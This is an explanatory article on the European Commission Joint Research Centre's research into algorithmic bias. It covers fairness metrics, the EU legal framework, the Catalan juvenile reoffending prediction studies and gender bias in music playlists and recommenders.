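# Joint Research Centre research on algorithmic fairness and bias

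## Who studies algorithmic bias at the Joint Research Centre, and under what rules?

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's in-house science service. Its researchers supply evidence to the officials who draft and enforce EU policy. Since 2018, some of them have studied algorithmic bias. They examine whether, and why, software that scores, ranks or recommends treats some groups of people worse than others. Their main studies cover young offenders in Catalonia, music recommendation, and people who oversee an AI system's advice on hiring and lending.

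A JRC paper does not state Commission policy. Tolan's *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), an early review of the field, carries the usual disclaimer that the scientific output "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission". The disclaimer matters because the Commission also proposes EU legislation, and readers can easily mistake a finding by its scientists for a statement of intent.

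Most of the bias research comes from the HUMAINT team ("Human behaviour and machine intelligence"). It began in March 2018 as a project in the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies, where JRC staff and outside researchers studied how machine intelligence affects human behaviour. It is now a permanent part of the JRC and, according to the European Commission's page *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, its priorities include methods for trustworthy AI and scientific contributions to EU AI policy. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which the JRC hosts, has the narrower job of providing technical support for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The EU Policy Lab, also at the JRC, works with behavioural science, foresight and design, so it is more interested in how people respond to a system than in how the system computes.

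The programme covers more than the three subjects above. AI Watch, the Commission's service for monitoring AI, lists facial analysis and autonomous vehicles among the applications under study, along with gender and age bias in data, algorithms and research communities. As an example of bias in data, if few children appear in the street scenes used to train a pedestrian detector, it may detect children less reliably.

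### Measuring unequal treatment

Tolan's 2018 review, written as part of HUMAINT, is a good guide to where the team started. It covers algorithms that classify people to inform a decision, such as whether to lend money or release a defendant. It excludes recommender systems, so its definitions need some adapting to fit the later music studies.

The running example in the review is reoffending. An algorithm gives each defendant a risk score and labels as "high risk" everyone whose score passes a threshold. Some time later, records show who reoffended. Each person then falls into one of four cells: true positive (TP, labelled high risk and reoffended), false positive (FP, labelled high risk but did not reoffend), false negative (FN, labelled low risk but reoffended) and true negative (TN, labelled low risk and did not reoffend). Two error rates follow:

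False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)

False negative rate (FNR) = FN / (FN + TP)

The first is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk, and the second is the share of reoffenders wrongly labelled low risk.

Group fairness is the requirement that a chosen statistic be equal across groups, where the groups come from a protected attribute such as sex or ethnic origin. One version, demographic parity, looks only at the labels. Writing Ŷ = 1 for a high-risk label and A for the protected attribute, it requires

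P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

so that the same share of each group gets the high-risk label, whatever people went on to do. Error rate balance brings in the outcome and requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. To express how far a system falls short, researchers can use a disparity ratio, which divides a group's rate by the rate of a reference group:

Disparity ratio = rate in group b / rate in reference group a

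A ratio of 1 means parity. The ratio does not show the size of the underlying rates (2% against 1% gives the same ratio as 80% against 40%), so it is best read alongside them.

An invented example shows how the measures behave. In group A, the reference group, 20 of 100 young people reoffend, and in group B, 40 of 100 do.

| | Group A | Group B | Disparity ratio (B/A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 12 | 36 | |
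| False negatives | 8 | 4 | |
| False positives | 8 | 24 | |
| True negatives | 72 | 36 | |
| Share labelled high risk | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| False positive rate | 8/80 = 10% | 24/60 = 40% | 4 |
| False negative rate | 8/20 = 40% | 4/40 = 10% | 0.25 |

Among people who do not reoffend, members of group B are four times as likely as members of group A to be labelled high risk, which looks unfair. Yet in both groups, 60% of those labelled high risk reoffend (12 of 20 in group A and 36 of 60 in group B), and 10% of those labelled low risk do (8 of 80 and 4 of 40). When a label corresponds to the same reoffending rate in each group, the labels are called calibrated, and calibration is also a group fairness criterion.

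The same conflict arose over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates reoffending risk for US courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 42% of black defendants medium or high risk, against 22% of white defendants. The ratio is about 1.9, so "more than twice" in Tolan's text is a slight overstatement. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that its scores were calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with equal scores reoffended at practically the same rate.

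They could both be right because of some arithmetic that Tolan takes from proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. Let p be a group's base rate, the share who reoffend, and let PPV be the share of people labelled high risk who do. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

True positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the share of the group who are false positives, and dividing that by 1 − p gives the false positive rate among people who did not reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match unless the predictions are perfect. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict, so someone has to choose which criterion counts. Tolan concludes that the choice depends on the moral context of each decision.

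The review also describes how each criterion fails. A decision-maker can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, which later gives the second group a bad track record. Police could lower a group's false positive rate by arresting more innocent people, whom the algorithm would then correctly label low risk. A designer can deliberately discriminate and still satisfy calibration by leaving out information that would tell individuals apart, as US lenders once did when they judged applicants by neighbourhood. The main alternative, individual fairness, requires similar people to get similar treatment but doesn't specify who decides what counts as similar.

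A deeper problem is that the data itself can be biased, which no fairness metric can detect on its own. Researchers rarely observe reoffending itself, so they rely on records of new arrests or new cases. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate rises, and some of its apparent "true positives" are people whose equivalents in the other group were never caught. The records also depend on past decisions, because courts can't see what jailed defendants would have done if released. Tolan cites work by Kallus and Zhou on police stops, in which a classifier adjusted for fairness still discriminated because the adjustment didn't account for which people had ended up in the data.

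### Statistical bias and unlawful discrimination

Tolan treats bias as a technical concept, meaning a systematic deviation from a true state, and fairness as a normative one. Unlawful discrimination is narrower than either. EU law divides it into direct and indirect discrimination, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually called the Racial Equality Directive, defines both. Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless there is an objective justification: the rule must pursue a legitimate aim, by suitable means that go no further than the aim requires.

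An algorithm that takes ethnic origin as an input and marks people down for it may discriminate directly, while one that uses postcodes, and so marks down mostly people of one origin, may discriminate indirectly. Tolan links unequal error rates to indirect discrimination. That seems right, but a disparity ratio of 4 would not be enough to establish it, because the directive sets no numerical threshold for a "particular disadvantage" and the justification test would still apply. National rules may allow claimants to prove indirect discrimination with statistics. Once the facts raise a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the other side, except in criminal procedures.

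The scope of these rules is uneven. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground", including sex, race, ethnic origin, age and disability. But according to the official explanations, reproduced on the *Article 21* page of FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, it binds only EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. The equality directives apply to private employers and businesses, and their coverage varies by ground. According to the summary *Scope of EU non-discrimination law*, protection is widest for race and ethnicity, covering work, welfare systems, and goods and services. For sex, it covers work, social security, and goods and services. For age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, it covers only work. The Racial Equality Directive's list of areas does not include policing or sentencing.

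Two of the JRC studies use nationality as a protected attribute, but the EU equality directives do not. Under Article 3(2), the Racial Equality Directive "does not cover difference of treatment based on nationality". The Employment Equality Directive, which covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, has the same clause. Article 21(2) of the Charter prohibits nationality discrimination within the scope of the EU Treaties, but it corresponds to Article 18 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In *Vatsouras and Koupatantze* (2009), the Court of Justice held that this rule does not cover differences between EU citizens and nationals of other countries. A French applicant whom a German lender turns down for being French therefore has a stronger claim than a Moroccan applicant turned down for being Moroccan. Someone from outside the EU needs another argument, such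 as that nationality stood in for ethnic origin. The thematic report *Links between migration and discrimination* (2009) set out to examine protection in that situation. A gap between nationals and foreigners in a JRC study may therefore be a serious finding about fairness without amounting to discrimination under the directives.

### Rules for automated systems

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. In its 2023 *SCHUFA Holding* judgment, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision where a lender draws strongly on it, so a token human sign-off may not be enough to avoid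 the rule. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's separate Digital Omnibus proposal on data law sought to replace this right with a different kind of provision.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and puts detailed requirements on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as examples. The law's list of these uses, *Annex III*, includes recruitment, creditworthiness and tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, but not music recommendation. The Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance gives an example very close to the JRC's Catalan work: a score for the likelihood that a detained young suspect will reoffend, which officials weigh with other information.

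According to the European Commission's text of *Article 10*, providers of high-risk systems must examine training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases, and the data must be "sufficiently representative". The article does not specify a fairness metric or an acceptable disparity ratio, so providers face the choice that Tolan described.

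Testing for bias usually requires knowing who belongs to which group. Tolan reports broad agreement among computer scientists that hiding the protected attribute from an algorithm does not work, since other features reveal it, and notes that the GDPR made data on protected attributes hard to use. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly eases this difficulty. It replaces Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to correct bias, with Article 4a, which extends that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, other data (including synthetic data) must be inadequate for the task, and access and retention are strictly limited. The permission concerns the GDPR's "special categories", such as ethnic origin, religion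 and health. These do not include sex or nationality, so studies of those two attributes never depended on it.

Article 14 requires that people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the European Commission's text of *Article 14* describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output. The provision is based on the assumption that a person with these powers will reduce the risk. The JRC later ran an experiment on whether that holds for discrimination.

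Almost none of these rules are binding yet, though Article 4a already applies. The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Parliament and Council gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A system that conforms to these standards is legally presumed to comply with the requirements. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

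The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them, to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and take steps to reduce those risks. They include negative effects on fundamental rights, and the law explicitly mentions non-discrimination. The assessment covers recommender systems, so a large enough platform would have to consider whether its recommendations disadvantage a group, even though the AI Act does not class these systems as high-risk. The Digital Services Act also does not specify which metric to use.

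## Why did machine learning treat young offenders in Catalonia unequally?

HUMAINT researchers applied these fairness measures to records from the juvenile justice system of Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain. In *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness*, Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019) asked whether machine learning could predict reoffending better than the checklist professionals there already used, and whether its mistakes would fall equally on boys and girls, and on Spaniards and foreigners. Their models were experimental and no court used them.

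The data covered all 4,753 young people who finished a sentence in the Catalan system in 2010, for offences they had committed between the ages of 12 and 17. The team used follow-up records to see who had reoffended by the end of 2015. The comparison includes only the 855 whom professionals had assessed with a tool called SAVRY towards the end of their sentences. Of these, 321 (38%) reoffended. The assessments came too late to affect the sentences, and everyone left the system whatever their score, so the outcome is known for the whole group.

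### SAVRY and the models

SAVRY (Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth) lists 24 risk factors and six protective factors. A professional rates each risk factor low, moderate or high, using benchmarks in the manual. For past violence, no acts is low, one or two is moderate, and three or more is high. Other risk factors include school achievement, substance abuse and friends who offend. The protective factors, such as social support, are either present or absent. The risk ratings add up to a total of at most 48. The professional then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high, and this final rating need not follow the total. Tolan and colleagues treated the total and the final rating as two separate predictors.

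They compared these with seven kinds of machine learning model, each trained on three sets of information. The "static" set contained demographics and criminal history, including sex, nationality, age at the time of the offence and number of earlier offences. The SAVRY set contained the individual ratings, summary scores and the expert's final rating, but not sex or nationality. The third set combined the two. The team trained each model on part of the group and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts until every person had a prediction, and repeated this 50 times with different random splits.

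The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| SAVRY total | 0.64 |
| Expert's final rating | 0.66 |
| Best model, SAVRY information only | 0.66 |
| Best model, static information only | 0.70 |
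| Best model, both | 0.71 |

These scores are modest but typical. COMPAS, for example, scores between 0.68 and 0.71. Machine learning on SAVRY information alone did no better than the expert, and the improvement came from the demographic and criminal history data. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, did about as well as a neural network, so the improvement did not depend on sophisticated methods.

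### Who bore the errors

The models that predicted best also treated groups least equally. Among young people who did not reoffend, the models labelled foreigners high-risk almost twice as often as Spaniards. They were also more likely to give Spaniards who did reoffend a low-risk label. Boys fared worse than girls. When the team reran the experiment in 2020, logistic regression with static information wrongly flagged boys three or four times as often as girls.

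Tolan and colleagues treated disparity ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. They took this range from US practice and note that it has no legal status in Catalonia. For foreigners as a whole, both the SAVRY total and the expert's rating stayed within this range, and the paper's abstract calls SAVRY "in general fair".

When the team split foreigners by national group, the SAVRY total exceeded the fairness limits for Maghrebi youths (those from north-west African countries such as Morocco), who were more likely than Spaniards to be wrongly labelled high risk. This gap was wider in the experts' final ratings than in the total. The SAVRY total was closer to parity for Latin Americans, a difference concealed by the average for "foreigners". Machine learning widened the gap for both groups once it had static information.

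### Base rates

Tolan and colleagues trace much of the inequality to differences in base rates of reoffending. In the records, 46% of foreigners and 55% of Maghrebi youths reoffended, compared with 32% of Spaniards. The rate was 40% for boys and 20% for girls. A model that learns from such records will treat being foreign, or anything correlated with it, as a sign of risk. In their logistic regression on the combined information, being Maghrebi raised the predicted probability of reoffending by about 15 percentage points, other things being equal, and being female lowered it by about 20.

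Counting the people in each group shows how a gap in base rates leads to a gap in false positives. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of the people a model flags go on to reoffend (the PPV) and the model misses 40% of reoffenders (the FNR). Both percentages are assumptions for illustration, and only the base rates come from the study.

| Per 1,000 young people | Foreigners | Spaniards |
|---|---|---|
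| Reoffend | 460 | 320 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of reoffenders) | 276 | 192 |
| Wrongly flagged (40% of everyone flagged) | 184 | 128 |
| Do not reoffend | 540 | 680 |
| False positive rate | 184/540 = 34% | 128/680 = 19% |

In the formula from Tolan's 2018 review, only the factor p / (1 − p) differs between the two groups here, at 0.85 for foreigners and 0.47 for Spaniards. The false positive rate is therefore 1.8 times as high for foreigners, close to the "almost twice" that the study found. With the Maghrebi base rate, it would be 49%. A higher base rate hurts people who do not reoffend because the model flags more of their group and the wrong flags fall on fewer people. The study's models also missed fewer foreign than Spanish reoffenders, which makes the gap wider than in this illustration.

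### Two attempts to remove the cause

Arithmetic alone can't show that base rates caused the gap in these particular models, so Miron, Tolan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* by changing the training data in two ways. They did not recommend either change as a remedy.

For the first change, the researchers repeated some people's records in the training data until two groups had the same base rate. This lowered AUC by about 0.01 on average. In models with static information, it considerably reduced the disparities for foreigners and for girls, often to within the limits. But it made little difference to models trained only on SAVRY information, so base rates could not fully explain the disparities.

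The second change was a published method called "learning fair representations", which rewrites each person's data so that it no longer reveals group membership. It reduced disparities by a similar amount but lowered AUC by about 0.06. That is a large loss here, because it left the best models at about 0.66, the level the experts had already reached without machine learning.

Neither change guaranteed parity. Equalising base rates between Spaniards and foreigners left Maghrebi youths outside the limits, and with one model the disparity for Latin Americans reversed in their favour. Some corrections for sex went too far, making girls who did not reoffend more likely than boys to be wrongly flagged. Miron and colleagues suggest that this happened because there were so few girls. There were 108, and the base rate implies that only 22 reoffended, so repeating a few records can change the results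 a lot.

In closing the gap, both methods increased errors for the group that had previously done better, so more Spaniards who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk. With the combined information, the second method did not lower the false positive rate for foreigners, so the disparity ratio improved only because the rate for Spaniards rose.

### Why deleting sex and nationality is not enough

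Leaving protected attributes out of the data did not prevent unequal treatment. The SAVRY-only models never had sex or nationality as inputs, but they still exceeded the limits for Maghrebi youths.

Other inputs also carry information about whether a youth is foreign. On average, professionals rated foreigners higher than Spaniards for friends who offend and for disrupted care in childhood, and lower for attention problems and anger. These differences nearly cancel out in the SAVRY total, which averages 16.3 for foreigners and 15.3 for Spaniards. A model that sets its own weights may not preserve that balance. Of the 24 risk factors, having friends who offend differs most between reoffenders and non-reoffenders, so a model trained to predict reoffending may give it extra weight, which would raise foreigners' scores. The SAVRY information also includes the expert's final rating, which had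 its own disparity for Maghrebi youths.

Using fewer inputs may not help either. Miron and colleagues cite earlier research in which models using only age and number of previous crimes still produced unequal results. They also see problems with setting a separate threshold for each group. This can equalise error rates, but it openly holds people to different standards, and it reduces public safety or harms people who would not have reoffended.

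The models are also of little use for planning treatment, which is part of what professionals use SAVRY for. When given all the available information, they relied mostly on facts a teenager cannot change, such as sex, nationality, province and criminal record, so their scores would hardly change with treatment.

### How far the findings can be trusted

The weakest part of the data is the outcome, reoffending, which the researchers measured by rearrest. They acknowledge that stricter policing may have inflated the base rates of some groups, but they could not determine by how much in either paper.

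Later figures on adults give a rough idea of how much the definition of reoffending might matter. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons and counted as reoffenders only people who returned to prison under a new sentence. By that measure, 42% of foreigners and 37% of nationals reoffended, a gap of 5 points instead of 14. Women even had a higher rate than men. Adult prisoners are a different population, and a new sentence also begins with an arrest, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of policing. It does show that the base rates behind the 2019 result are not fixed.

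The comparison also put SAVRY at somewhat of a disadvantage. Its final rating is meant to reflect the risk of violent reoffending, and according to nkundiushuti and Tolan's *Machine Learning may lead to unfairness*, a blog post about the study, its designers focused mainly on violent crime and male juveniles. But neither paper limits the outcome to violent offences. The models were trained to predict the same outcome they were tested on, while the SAVRY total is a simple sum that was not fitted to Catalan data. Reviews of studies elsewhere put SAVRY's AUC at about 0.71, the same as the best model here, so the models' accuracy advantage might shrink or disappear if the task were to predict violence. The fairness results could change as well, since the differences in base rates between groups may not be the same for violent reoffending.

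False positive rates, unlike AUC, depend on the threshold between low and high risk. For the models and the SAVRY total, the team chose the threshold that maximised the average of the share of reoffenders correctly flagged and the share of non-reoffenders correctly cleared. This gives the two groups equal importance, which a court might not do. For the experts, only a rating of "high" counted as a flag, which made them look lenient, with fewer false alarms and more missed reoffenders. Both papers report disparities only at these thresholds, and different ones would have changed every ratio.

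The sample is small and not quite typical. Professionals tended to use SAVRY on young people with a higher risk of violence, so the 855 do not represent all 4,753. The published base rates imply that 127 of the 855 were Maghrebi and that 57 of those did not reoffend. The false positive rate for Maghrebi youths therefore depends on 57 people, and changing one person's label moves it by almost two percentage points. The error bars in both papers show only how much results vary when the computer repeats the experiment on the same people, not how much they would vary with another year's cohort.

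The main result still stands, because the disparity for foreigners appeared with different models and different sets of inputs, and in the direction expected from the base rates. The exact ratio is much less certain, and so is the claim that SAVRY is fair.

### Later studies

Singh and Castillo's work is the closest follow-up, although it comes from outside the JRC. Castillo, of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, co-wrote the 2019 paper with three others. The later work concerns RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. RisCanvi applies logistic regression to 43 features, and prison staff consider the resulting risk level when evaluating inmates, for instance for parole. External audits had found that it missed many reoffenders and that its false positive rates differed significantly between nationals and foreigners. Among people released in 2019, it missed 84% of those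 who later returned to prison.

The researchers searched for simple points-based models of similar accuracy and kept the 78 with the smallest gaps in error rates. They gave each person the lowest score from any of these models. The largest gap in false positive rates between any two groups was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for a more complex model that an audit had recommended. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares described above, was practically the same (70.6% against 70.7%).

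This result is more hopeful than the JRC team's and suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates can be small when researchers have thousands of cases and build fairness into the search. But the conflict with calibration remains, and the lenient scoring rule led to more missed reoffenders. The pool's scores missed 31% of them, compared with 17% for a points-based model chosen for accuracy alone.

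Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui (2026), in *Scoping review on the integration of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, found only five studies of young offenders that linked machine learning to a structured risk tool. The gain in AUC ranged from nothing to 0.09. The Catalan study had the largest gain, from 0.64 to 0.73, but also the smallest sample. Its 0.73 comes from the best of many models in the 2020 rerun, and Miron and colleagues put the average gain at 0.04. The studies also used different baselines. In Florida and Washington State, complex methods added almost nothing over logistic regression, which the Catalan papers count as machine learning. Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui found that few studies tested for fairness. The Catalan study did, and all the disparities they report come from Miron and colleagues.

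### The link to EU policy

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, which proposed to judge risk by the sector and by the particular use. Miron and colleagues argued that predicting reoffending is high-risk on both counts. They wrote that human oversight "could be an appropriate response" to the danger of automated discrimination, but wanted more research on how people and algorithms make decisions together. Their article appeared in June 2020, so it can't have been a source for the White Paper's criteria. The 2019 paper came early enough to have been one, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was.

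In its 2021 case for the AI Act, the Commission listed criminal justice among the areas where biased AI could violate fundamental rights. It also warned that seemingly neutral data can stand in for a protected characteristic, citing ProKid, a discontinued Amsterdam tool that used postal codes to assess the risk that children and young people would offend. In the Catalan data, other information likewise stands in for nationality when nationality is deleted. But legal scholars and computer scientists had been describing this problem since at least 2016, so the shared argument is not evidence that the Commission took it from the JRC.

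## Do music recommenders disadvantage women artists?

In the JRC working paper *Playlisting Favorites*, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2018) asked whether Spotify's own playlists helped explain why women made up only about a fifth of the streaming service's most successful artists. A place on Today's Top Hits, the most-followed playlist they studied, adds about 20 million streams to a song. The other possible explanation was that women released fewer songs. The two explanations call for different remedies, because changing the playlists does little for women who never release a song.

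### Spotify's editors

Aguiar and colleagues looked for bias in seven large playlists by comparing songs that seemed equally promising, given the artist's past streams, the genre, the tempo and other features. Among 6,650 songs by leading artists, those with a woman in either of the first two credits were 1.4 percentage points more likely than others to appear on Today's Top Hits, a large difference given that only about 2% of all the songs appeared there. Songs by women alone were 1.2 percentage points less likely to appear on the rap playlist RapCaviar. However, editors may respond to some quality missing from the data, which would look like bias if it were more common in songs by one gender.

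The team's second method, an outcome-based test, avoids this problem by looking at how songs did after the editors had ranked them. It uses New Music Friday, a set of weekly playlists on which Spotify's editors in each country rank new releases. Let q be a song's true appeal and q′ the editor's estimate of it:

q′ = q + βF + ε

F is 1 for a song by a woman and 0 otherwise, β is the editor's bias, and ε is random error. Editors rank songs by q′. If β is negative, a woman's song needs more appeal than a man's to reach the same rank, so women's songs should then get more streams than men's songs at that rank. If they get fewer, the editors have favoured women.

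The team applied the test to songs ranked in the top 20 in 26 countries during 2017, and checked whether each one reached the country's daily top 200. Songs by women alone were 3.7 percentage points less likely to do so than other songs at the same rank, which suggests that editors favoured women. However, the result depends on which songs count as women's. The gap shrank to 1.6 points when the team counted every song whose first credited artist was a woman, and disappeared when a woman in either of the first two credits was enough. Under this loosest definition, women's songs in the top ten were 2.9 points more likely to reach the top 200, which suggests bias against women.

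To measure the playlists' overall effect, Aguiar and colleagues estimated how many songs by women the seven large playlists would have included without bias. They then added 26.8 million streams for each song gained and subtracted the same number for each song lost.

| Songs counted as women's | Share of songs | Share of streams | Share of streams without the estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All credited artists are women | 13.0% | 12.4% | 14.7% |
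| Women or mixed groups | 13.2% | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| First artist is a woman | 16.4% | 22.5% | 22.9% |
| Either of the first two is a woman | 22.0% | 31.8% | 31.6% |

The correction never changes women's share of streams by more than 2.3 percentage points, so the team attributes the low share mainly to the low share of songs by women entering Spotify. Among new songs whose first artist had a recognisable first name, that name was a woman's in about one in five. This is close to women's 22.5% share of streams when songs are classified by first artist, so there is little sign that women's share fell between release and success. The comparison is rough, because the team could match names for only 30% of the songs and the method works only for solo artists.

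It also does not explain why so few songs by women reach the platform. In the United States, women made up 38% of musicians and singers. The authors note that past discrimination may deter some women from recording. They write that explaining the low share does not justify it, and suggest that efforts to bring more music by women onto the platform might help.

The 2021 version, *Playlisting Favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel), concentrates on New Music Friday. It applied the outcome-based test to 14,747 playlist entries and again found that songs by women attracted fewer streams than men's songs at the same rank. On average, editors ranked women's songs 1.4 places higher than their later streams warranted, although this advantage appeared only outside the top ten.

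Weaker promotion elsewhere could also have held back women's streams. To check this, Aguiar and his two coauthors repeated the test using only first-week streams, and then accounted for how many people followed the other playlists carrying each song. The results barely changed. Aguiar had moved from the JRC to the University of Zurich by then, and his coauthors were at American universities, so only the 2018 version is a JRC paper.

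### Algorithms trained on listening histories

People choose the songs on New Music Friday, but many other recommendations come from collaborative filtering, in which an algorithm recommends items to a user based on the recorded behaviour of many users. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such algorithms change the balance between male and female artists. The team used two public datasets from Last.fm, a music platform that keeps its users' listening histories. In both, men made up about 82% of the artists whose gender the team could identify and more than 70% of the users.

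The team first measured what users already listened to. Let S(u, a) be 1 if user u has listened to artist a, and 0 otherwise. For a group of users G and a category of artists C, the preference ratio is

PR(G, C) = [sum of S(u, a) over users in G and artists in C] / [sum of S(u, a) over users in G and all artists]

This is the share of the group's listening choices that fall in the category. It counts an artist once per listener, however often that listener played them. Calculating the same ratio for the recommendations gives a second figure, and bias disparity is the relative change between the two:

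BD(G, C) = (PR of recommendations − PR of listening history) / PR of listening history

If women make up 20% of the artists in users' histories and 15% of those recommended, the bias disparity for women is (0.15 − 0.20) / 0.20 = −0.25. For men, whose share rises from 80% to 85%, it is about +0.06. The same five-point shift produces a disparity four times as large in magnitude for women because their starting share is a quarter of men's.

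Shakespeare and colleagues compared four algorithms, each of which recommended five artists per user. One recommended the most popular artists and another the highest-rated. A third, a nearest-neighbour method, based its recommendations on what users with similar tastes had listened to. The fourth, matrix factorisation, represented each user and artist as a short list of numbers learned from the data, then combined a user's numbers with an artist's to predict how much the user would like the artist.

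All four recommenders raised men's share and lowered women's. Recommending the most popular artists distorted the balance by far the most, while matrix factorisation and the nearest-neighbour method distorted it least, by similar amounts. Matrix factorisation was also the most accurate on the larger of the two listening records, so less distortion did not mean less accuracy there.

Popularity explains much of this pattern. Women made up about 18% of the less popular artists but only 16% of the most popular fifth in one dataset and 13% in the other. In both datasets, each of the five most-played male acts had more plays than any woman, so a top five ranked by plays would include no women.

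The other three algorithms had the easier task of choosing from ten artists that the team had withheld from each user's history, so the test measures how they order artists a person already listens to. A real service chooses from a far larger catalogue and might distort the gender balance either more or less than in this test.

### Passing a bias on

The team then looked only at people for whom women made up more than 60% of the artists they listened to, just 100 users in one sample and 400 in the other. The effect reversed, with women's share rising and men's falling. Matrix factorisation again changed the balance least, while the nearest-neighbour method pushed further towards whichever gender was in the majority.

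Shakespeare and colleagues infer from this reversal that the algorithms pass on, and often amplify, a preference already in the data. An algorithm that always favoured men would have lowered women's share in both experiments. The researchers report no evidence that the algorithms create new forms of bias, but this doesn't prove that they create none. A more direct test would be to check whether users who listen to men and women equally get balanced recommendations.

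A bias could grow even if the algorithm only passes it on. If users follow the recommendations and the algorithm learns from what they play next, then after a fall from 20% to 15%, the next round would start from 15%. The study covered a single round and did not measure long-term effects.

Missing data is a more basic weakness. The team could identify gender for only 27% of artists in one dataset and 31% in the other, and discarded users with too many unidentified artists in their histories. The results therefore describe listeners whose favourite artists are well documented. Most Last.fm users also live in Western countries. The team treated gender as only male or female, classified bands by the gender of most of their members, and left out evenly mixed bands.

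The JRC's part in this study was small. Gómez was the only author affiliated with the JRC, and she was also affiliated with Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, where Shakespeare, Porcaro and Castillo worked. The funding came from TROMPA, an EU Horizon 2020 research project, rather than from a JRC programme.

### Two meanings of bias

Aguiar and colleagues found that playlists put together by editors favoured women, while Shakespeare and colleagues found that standard algorithms favoured men when run on old listening data. The studies examined different systems, and neither tested the personalised recommendations that Spotify users receive, so both findings could be true of the same platform.

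The outcome-based test compares a song's rank with its later success, whereas bias disparity compares recommendations with past listening. If listeners avoided women's songs out of prejudice, an editor who ranked those songs lower because they would attract fewer streams would pass the outcome-based test, as Aguiar and colleagues acknowledge. An algorithm that exactly reproduced the listeners' 80/20 split would have a bias disparity of zero. Both methods use listeners' behaviour as the baseline, much as the Catalan models used recorded reoffending, and neither can show whether that baseline is fair.

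### Diversity and fairness

A service could try to correct an imbalance by making its recommendations more diverse. Porcaro, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Diversity in Information Access Systems*, argue that this can lead to fairer results but that diversity and fairness are separate values. Engineers first diversified search results to deal with ambiguous queries and repetition, whereas fairness measures were a response to social problems from the start. Many measures of diversity describe variety, but a playlist can cover ten genres without including a single woman. Even a playlist with many women may be unfair if their songs always come last.

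The paper equates one kind of diversity, an even spread across groups, with group fairness. The two are equivalent only if the groups are the same size. Demographic parity, as Tolan defined it, requires a system to select the same share of each group. In a catalogue where 18% of artists are women, women would receive 18% of the recommendations under demographic parity, but 50% under an even spread. A service that promises "fair and diverse" recommendations has to choose between these targets.

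Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, recruited 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music. For four weeks, participants received a three-minute mix every weekday. One group heard a different electronic genre each day and the other heard only trance. After each mix, participants could open a playlist with the full tracks. A median of 15 people per session did so in the varied group, compared with 9 in the trance group.

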